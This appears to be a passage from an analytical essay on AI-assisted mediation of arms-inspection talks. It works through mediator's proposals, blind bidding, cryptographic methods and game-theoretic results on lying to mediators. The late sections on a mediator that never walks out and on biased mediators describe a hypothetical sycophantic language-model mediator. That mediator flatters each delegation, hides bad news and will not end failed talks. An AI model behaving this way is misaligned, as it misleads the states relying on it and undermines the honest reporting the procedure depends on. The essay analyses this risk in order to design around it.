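Human mediators already have a way to use both sides' confidences while saying very little. In a *mediator's proposal*, both parties receive the same terms and answer in secret. The SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee's *SDNY Mediator Tip Sheet* (2022), written for mediators at a federal court in New York, describes the procedure. In the inspection talks it would go like this:

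1. A has moved up to 13 inspections and B has come down to 19, and neither will move again.
2. Both agree to receive a proposal.
3. The mediator sends each of them the same number, 16.
4. Each answers yes or no to the mediator alone.
5. If both say yes, they have a deal at 16. Otherwise, both hear only that there is no deal.

What they learn depends on how they answered. The table assumes that each says yes to any number it would really accept.

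| A's answer | B's answer | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | B's limit is 16 or lower | A's limit is 16 or higher |
| Yes | No | B's limit is above 16 | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing | A's limit is below 16 |
| No | No | Nothing | Nothing |

In the example, both say yes. If the proposal fails, a party that rejected it doesn't find out whether the other accepted, as Clifford Chance's *Settlement proposals from the mediator* (2016) explains. Advocate's *Mediator settlement proposals* adds that when there are only two parties, one that accepted will know that the other refused. B mainly wants to hide its willingness to settle for a low number, and the rule protects this more sensitive information because A can't discover it by voting no. If A votes yes and B refuses, A learns only that B wants more than 16, which B has already been saying.

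To learn through a proposal that B would accept 16, A must therefore bind itself to 16, whereas in the five-question search it learned this without committing to anything.

The protection weakens if the mediator makes several proposals. If it tried 10, 11 and 12 in turn, A could accept each one and end up with a treaty at exactly B's limit. Under the New York guide, the proposal ends the process. Naming a number can compromise the mediator's neutrality, so it should normally have no further role. This is a considerable drawback, since a single failed proposal may end the mediation. A company could start a fresh instance of the model, but the delegates would still remember the number.

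*Mediator Proposals* (2021), published on the Canadian legal website Slaw, describes a gentler step. The mediator presents a conditional idea as her own and asks each side only to consider it. Either side can refuse without losing face or suggest changes. But a delegation that can discuss the idea without committing to it can also use the discussion to probe for the other side's confidences.

If the mediator always proposes the midpoint between the two sides' limits, A can work out B's limit from the proposal. The mediator could instead pick a number at random from those both sides would accept, here 12 to 20. If A had thought every limit from 1 to 32 equally likely, a proposal of 16 would leave sixteen possible limits for B. A should then give B's actual limit, 12, a chance of only about 7%, and no limit a chance above about 13%. Both sides would still find the proposal acceptable, but one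 of them could get nearly all the gain by chance.

The mediator could also base the number on the evidence alone, so that it depends on neither side's secrets. But if the evidence supported 22 inspections, A would refuse, and the talks would fail even though both sides would have accepted any of nine other numbers. The New York guide tells mediators to propose an amount at which the case might settle now, rather than what the case is worth.

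The timing of a proposal should not depend on the secrets either. If the mediator makes a proposal only when the limits overlap, A can infer from it that a deal is possible and may hold out for a better one. The parties can avoid this by fixing the date in advance and having the mediator propose a number even if the limits don't overlap.

### Blind bidding

In *blind bidding*, each side enters a secret figure, and software announces a deal only if the two overlap. Slaw suggests "blind final offers" as a next step for parties who are already close. If A enters 20 as the most it will pay and B enters 12 as the least it will accept, the software announces a deal, and a simple rule would set the amount at the midpoint, 16. If A enters 10 instead, the software tells both sides that there is no deal.

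When the parties enter their true limits, blind bidding finds every possible deal, while a mediator's single proposal can fall outside the range both would accept. But blind bidding also reveals more. If it fails, each side learns that the other would not accept its figure, whereas a party that rejects a mediator's proposal learns nothing. If it produces a deal at the midpoint, A can calculate B's exact figure. That matters less once A is bound to 16, but when the treaty comes up for renewal, A will remember that B would once have settled for 12. The software could hide B's exact figure by choosing a random number from the overlap instead of the midpoint.

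The operator also has to limit the number of rounds. If B kept its bid at 12 and A could start at 6 and raise its bid by one each time, the software would announce a deal as soon as A reached 12, and A would learn B's bid. The software also can't explain to either side why the result is reasonable, and a government may need that explanation when it presents the treaty at home.

### Secure hardware and cryptography

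Even with separation and blind bidding, the company that runs the system holds both states' limits. Its staff could read them, and so could a hacker or an intelligence service that broke in. Secure hardware runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that the operator can't inspect. It can also give each state evidence of which program is running, but the states then have to trust the chip's maker.

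*Secure multi-party computation* reduces the need to trust any one company or machine. Suppose two organisations each run a server, and the software keeps only the last two digits of every sum. B splits its limit of 12 into 71 and 41, which add up to 112, and sends one number to each server. A does the same with its limit of 20, using 55 and 65. Because each state picks its first number at random, neither server can work out a limit from the numbers it holds.

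| | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|
| Share of B's limit | 71 | 41 |
| Share of A's limit | 55 | 65 |
| Sum, last two digits | 26 | 06 |

The servers then publish their sums, which add up to 32, and half of that is the midpoint, 16. Neither server receives 12 or 20, and the two would have to collude to recover them. Checking first whether the limits overlap requires a more elaborate version of the same method.

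Such methods suit a fixed calculation, but a private session is an open-ended conversation. Huang and colleagues contrast these methods on this point with their own training, which handles conversation but offers no cryptographic guarantee. The methods also need more computation as the numbers exchanged get larger, as Rani notes, whereas adding noise to an offer needs almost none.

Duddu and He warn that a model running on secure hardware can still leak secrets in its answers, and the same applies to cryptography. In the two-server example, A can work out B's limit from the midpoint it receives, even though the cryptography works as intended.

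## Lying to the mediator, and what any design can achieve

Suppose a mediator flatters nobody and keeps every confidence. It privately asks two states, A and B, for their limits and proposes the midpoint. A would accept at most 20 inspections and B needs at least 12, so if both report honestly, the mediator proposes 16. But if B is honest, A does better by reporting 14, which lowers the proposal to 13. B has the same temptation in the other direction and might report 18. If both misreport this way, A's stated maximum is below B's stated minimum, and the mediator tells them that no deal is possible.

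This failure does not involve sycophancy, and a human mediator using the same rule would fail in the same way. The parties need an *incentive compatible* rule, under which each does at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying, provided the other is honest. By the revelation principle, a basic result of game theory, any outcome that parties would reach by lying under another rule can also be reached under an incentive compatible one, if the mediator can commit to following it. A designer therefore needs to consider only incentive compatible rules.

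### Why a go-between may add nothing

Disputants lie to each other because the truth would weaken their position. Fey and Ramsay (2010) argue in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that disputants have the same reason to lie to a mediator. In their example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 makes a single demand, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. The loss from war would be 0.1 for country 1 and either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, for country 2. Only country 2 knows how large its own loss would be.

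Suppose country 1 would win a war 40% of the time. Country 2 then expects 0.6 from fighting, minus its losses from the war, so it will settle for 0.5 of the territory if those losses are small and for 0.1 if they are large. Country 1 can safely demand 0.5. If it demands 0.9 instead, half the time it gets 0.9. The other half it gets a war worth 0.3 (0.4 minus losses of 0.1), so the average is 0.6. It therefore demands 0.9 and accepts an even chance of war.

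Talking first doesn't help. If country 1 believed the claim "war would do us little harm", it would lower its demand to 0.5, so country 2 would make that claim whether or not it was true. A mediator who hears country 2 in private can't both learn the truth and use it. If she passes on what she hears, country 2 has the same reason to lie to her. If she keeps it to herself, country 2 can safely tell her the truth, but country 1 knows no more than before and makes the same demand.

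Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for a large class of disputes, whatever the mediator wants and however many private meetings she holds. Their proof applies when the secret is a party's own cost of fighting, either side is free to reject a settlement, and the mediator has no information of her own and can't offer rewards or punishments. Under those conditions, the two sides can reach any outcome without her that they could reach with her.

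In the proof, each side announces its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which gives a result that neither can rig alone. They use that result as the random draw to pick what the mediator would have recommended, and both go to war if either departs from it. Honesty was each side's best choice with the mediator, so it is still the best choice without one.

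The theorem covers only what a mediator can do by carrying information. Fey and Ramsay note that Norway helped bring about the Oslo accords by giving cover for secret talks when direct negotiation with the Palestinians faced strong opposition in Israel. A mediator may also think of a trade-off that neither side considered. The model leaves this out because its parties already know every possible deal.

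### The record of real disputes

Fey and Ramsay tested their prediction on records of 688 crises between 1937 and 1984, with each crisis divided into phases. An earlier analysis had found that mediation helped. Fey and Ramsay separated cases in which a third party only acted as a go-between, with no fact-finding beforehand, from cases in which it arbitrated or brought about negotiations. They then compared phases of the same dispute.

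| Intervention | Estimated effect on the odds that the dispute ends | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Go-between without prior fact-finding | 1.5 times | 0.6 to 3.6 times |
| Arbitration or conciliation | 2.0 times | 1.0 to 3.8 times |

Only the second effect is statistically significant, which Fey and Ramsay take as support for their theory. But the two ranges, calculated here from their coefficients and standard errors, overlap almost completely. The data are consistent both with go-betweens having no effect and with their being as useful as arbitrators.

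An experiment they cite gives the theorem mixed support. In it, 212 students at the University of Maryland played Ecuador and Peru in a border crisis. Pairs whose mediator could only relay messages and act as a sounding board reached agreement more often than pairs with no mediator, which the theorem would not predict. But the mediated pairs' outcomes were no better on average and may have been worse.

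### How keeping quiet can prevent a war

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) reach the opposite conclusion about a mediator who also has no information, money or power of her own. In their model, each party is secretly strong or weak. Suppose each is equally likely to be either, and they are disputing something worth 100 points that war would shrink to 70. Two equally matched parties would get 35 each from a war, while a strong party would get all 70 against a weak one.

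Splitting everything equally would avoid war if both would accept it. But a strong party that knows nothing about its opponent expects 52.5 from fighting, the average of 70 and 35, so it refuses 50. The mediator therefore needs to find out who is strong. The best rule for her is this:

| What the parties report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70 for the strong party and 30 for the weak one five times in eight, and 50 each otherwise |
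| Both strong | Proposes 50 each half the time, and otherwise ends the mediation, which leads to war |

The last line is meant to deter weak parties from claiming to be strong. It looks perverse because two strong parties would both prefer 50 to a war that gives them 35.

| A weak party's expected points | Against a weak opponent | Against a strong opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 50 | 37.5 | 43.75 |
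| Claims to be strong | 62.5 | 25 | 43.75 |
| Claims to be strong, and the mediator never walks out | 62.5 | 50 | 56.25 |

Under the full rule, a weak party gains nothing by lying. If the mediator never ended the talks, a weak party would gain 12.5 points by pretending to be strong. The mediator cannot tell two strong parties from a pair that includes a liar, so it has to end the talks with some honest pairs too.

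The mediator also conceals from a strong party whether its opponent is strong or weak. A strong party that receives a proposal of 50 should accept if the opponent is strong, but would do better to fight if the opponent is weak. Under this rule the chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven, so fighting is worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 on average. That is the same as the proposal, so the strong party has no reason to refuse.

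If everyone follows the rule, 87.5% of disputes end peacefully. Direct talks cannot conceal a party's weakness in this way, because the party must admit it to its opponent, who then demands 70. Honesty therefore benefits a weak party less, and deterring lies takes a harsher penalty. Two strong parties have to fight 80% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers the overall chance of peace to 80%. That is the best result for honest direct talks of the simple kind Hörner and colleagues studied, though they could not rule out that much longer exchanges would do better.

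### Secret costs and secret strength

Hörner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the kind of information that is secret. In Fey and Ramsay's model, country 2's secret cost does not affect what country 1 would get from a war, so keeping country 1 uncertain about it does not change which settlements country 1 would accept. An opponent's strength does affect what a party would get from fighting, so uncertainty about it can make a party accept a settlement that it would reject if it knew more.

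The inspection talks could involve both kinds of secret. A may hide how much its government dislikes having foreigners on its bases, which is like a secret cost because it doesn't affect how B would fare without a treaty. A may also hide how many launchers it could build in a year if the talks failed, which is like secret strength because B's prospects in an arms race depend on it. A private session can help more with the question of launchers than with the dislike of foreigners on bases.

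Hörner and colleagues' result also requires a mediator who can commit to walking out. They find that a mediator who always looks for a peaceful settlement once the reports are in does no better than direct talks.

### The mediator in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this mediator on 144 people, mostly New York undergraduates, who played for real money. In each round, the computer paired them anonymously and told each whether they were strong or weak. In one part of the experiment, they sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In another, they reported their strength privately to a computer that followed the mediator's rule, which stayed on a screen at the front of the room. In a third, other participants acted as mediators. Half the sessions used the rule above. In the other half, only a third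 of players were strong, and the best rule then did not involve concealment.

| | Half of players strong | A third of players strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it to their opponent | 31% | 30% |
| Weak players who admitted it to a human mediator | 38% | 49% |
| Weak players who admitted it to the computer | 57% | 64% |
| Peace predicted under the computer's rule | 87.5% | 77.8% |

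People were much more honest with the computer, as the theory predicts. But peace was no more common than in direct talks, and in both versions it was much less common than predicted. With human mediators, peace was about eight percentage points less common than in direct talks.

When half the players were strong, the extra conflict had two main causes. Weak players who lied made the computer walk out more often, and honest strong players rejected more than a third of the equal splits it proposed. Casella and colleagues show that the rule itself causes the second problem. A strong party offered 50 expects the same payoff from accepting as from fighting, so any suspicion that the other side lied makes fighting the better choice. If one weak party in ten claimed to be strong, fighting would be worth 50.3 instead of 50, and a strong party acting only on that calculation would refuse every equal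 split. If all strong parties did so, peace would fall from 87.5% to about 56% even if everyone reported honestly.

The players were more willing to accept than this calculation implies. Their mistakes also reduced their individual earnings only slightly, which may be why they kept making them. In the version without concealment, a strong player could claim to be weak, reject whatever the computer proposed, and earn just as much as an honest one. Casella and colleagues suggest that some may have done this to keep control of the decision to fight.

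A rule with a lower predicted chance of peace might work better with real people. Suppose the mediator conceals less, proposing 50 each to an unequal pair only one time in five, and quits in 70% of cases where both parties claim to be strong. A weak party then expects 42 points from honesty and 40.5 from lying. A strong party offered 50 expects only 49 from fighting, or 49.4 if one weak party in ten lies. The predicted chance of peace is 82.5%, five percentage points below the best rule but above the 80% for direct talks. No one has tested this rule, and the laboratory results suggest that actual behaviour would fall short of this prediction too.

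There is some evidence that a mediator can improve results in practice. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) reports a simpler experiment in which only one player had a secret. Mediation made that player's messages more informative and raised payoffs moderately, although people still revealed less than the theory predicted.

### A mediator that never walks out

None of these papers discusses sycophancy, but their results suggest a danger besides biased assessments and leaks. In the model, weak parties are honest because the mediator sometimes ends the talks when both sides claim strength. A sycophantic mediator will struggle to do that. Each delegation has just told it in a private session that it is strong and asked for help. Ending the talks would disappoint both, and the mediator has no evidence that either has lied.

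If the parties come to expect that the mediator will never walk out, a weak party earns 56.25 by lying and 43.75 by telling the truth. If every weak party then claims to be strong, the mediator receives the same report from everyone and proposes 50 each. Strong parties refuse because they expect 52.5 from fighting. Only disputes between two weak parties, a quarter of the total, end in agreement, compared with 87.5% under the full rule.

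This is an inference from the model, and no one has tested it with a language model. Human mediators face the same pressure. Casella and colleagues paid their mediators 60 points for a successful proposal, 40 for walking out and 20 for a rejected proposal, partly to give them a reason to walk out. When half the players were strong and both sides claimed to be strong, the mediators walked out 36% of the time, compared with the 50% required by the computer's rule.

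The model that speaks with the delegations should therefore not decide whether to end the talks. A separate program could apply a rule that both states have approved, using a random draw that neither controls. Making the ending last is harder. Replacing a human mediator who has walked out can take months, but an operator can start a new instance of a model in seconds, and both states may want that once the talks have failed. Unless they have bound themselves to a substantial delay before restarting, each will take the threat of ending the talks less seriously from the start.

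### Why an ally's bias can help

A sycophantic mediator may be harmful because it is biased, but Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), which Fey and Ramsay discuss at length, that a good mediator need not be neutral. His mediator has some evidence of her own about how willing each side is to fight.

Suppose an outside power tells A that B will walk away from anything below 12 inspections. If the outsider only wants a treaty, it would say this whether or not it was true, because a more generous offer from A makes a treaty more likely. A therefore has no reason to believe it. If A knows that the outsider is its ally and also wants inspections kept low, A can believe the warning, because such an ally would not urge it to give ground unnecessarily. In Kydd's model, the mediator must be biased enough to be believed, but not too biased.

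A sycophantic mediator favours answers that A's delegates like, so it tends to leave out bad news. An ally would deliver that news when A needed to hear it, because an ally cares how the treaty turns out for A. When the sycophantic model tells A that B will give way, A learns very little, since the model would probably have said so whether or not it was true. It favours B in the same way when it talks to B's delegates, so neither state can treat it as an ally or correct for its bias as it could for a fixed one.

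A company could not solve the problem by building a mediator with a fixed bias towards A. B would object, and Kydd's argument depends on the mediator having independent evidence. Fey and Ramsay point out that if a biased mediator had to rely on what B told her, B would exaggerate its willingness to fight, knowing that A would believe the mediator.

### The limit on any procedure

Better mediators cannot entirely remove the incentive to lie. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) for a buyer and a seller who each have a secret limit. The inspection talks fit their setting if the treaty is the thing for sale and the number of inspections is the price. A is then the buyer, who will accept at most 20 inspections, and B is the seller, who will accept no fewer than 12.

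According to the theorem, no procedure can guarantee a deal every time one would benefit both sides, if all of the following hold:

- Each side's limit is private, independent of the other's, and could lie anywhere in a continuous range.
- The ranges overlap in such a way that nobody can be sure in advance whether a deal is possible.
- Each side values every unit of the price equally and doesn't mind risk.
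- Each side takes part voluntarily and reports whatever serves it best.
- No outsider adds money or other benefits.

Blind bidding with deals at the midpoint shows the loss this causes. Suppose each state thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 32. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983 how rational bidders could then behave. On the inspection scale, A enters two thirds of its limit plus 2⅔, and B enters two thirds of its limit plus 8.

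With limits of 20 and 12, both states enter 16 and just reach a deal. If B's limit were 13, it would enter about 16.7, and the talks would fail even though both states would have accepted any number from 13 to 20. In general, they reach a deal only when their limits are at least eight inspections apart. They miss 44% of the deals that would have benefited both, but these are the least valuable, so they still obtain 84% of the total possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that under these assumptions no other procedure would obtain more on average.

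A more intelligent mediator would face the same limit, because it comes from what the parties gain by misreporting. A mediator's proposal is also subject to this limit, because it can fall outside the range both parties would accept.

The conditions also show what could be improved. A third state could reward both sides for signing, for example by paying for the inspections. Or the parties could establish for certain that a deal is possible. If everyone knew that A would accept at least 16 and B would accept at most 16, the mediator could propose 16 without asking either side anything.

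### What independent information changes

In both Kydd's model and Fey and Ramsay's, a mediator has more influence when she knows something the parties did not tell her. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both countries' leaders intelligence and war-gaming results indicating that neither would benefit from a war. He did not have to rely on either side's account of its own strength.

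Fey and Ramsay also report Burcu Savun's 2008 estimates of how often mediation succeeds, depending on how much independent information the mediator is likely to have.

| Mediator's independent information | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| Low | 6.0% |
| Medium | 18.2% |
| High | 39.7% |

Savun measured a mediator's information by its embassies in the disputing countries, its trade with them and its alliances. These ties also give a mediator influence over the parties, so information may not explain the whole effect.

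In the inspection talks, a mediator could check claims with satellite images, base records or a few trial inspections. A says that each visit closes a base for two days. If trial visits close bases for only half a day, A will find it harder to keep claiming that 14 is its limit. This evidence would also help against a slanted query, because the mediator could compare A's description with a record A did not write.

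Checking could replace some of the walk-outs. Suppose the mediator in the dispute over 100 points never ends the talks but checks 60% of claims of strength. A party caught lying gets 35 points against a weak opponent and 30 against a strong one, which it will accept because war would give it no more. A weak party then expects 42 points from lying and 43.75 from honesty, so it has no reason to lie, and no honest pair has to go to war to deter it. This calculation assumes that the checks never make mistakes, but a state that can hide launchers from satellites can probably fool some of them.

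States may also refuse to hand over the data. If both were willing to share it with each other, they might not need a mediator to interpret it. A mediator is more useful when B has classified satellite images that it would show the mediator but never A, and A would trust the mediator's report on whether the images reveal what is inside the storage halls. This would require both states to agree on how the mediator examines the images and exactly what it may report.

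Some private information can't be checked by inspection. Trial visits can show how long a base closes, but not how much A's government minds having foreign officers there or how many inspections it would accept before giving up on a treaty, so A can still lie about both.
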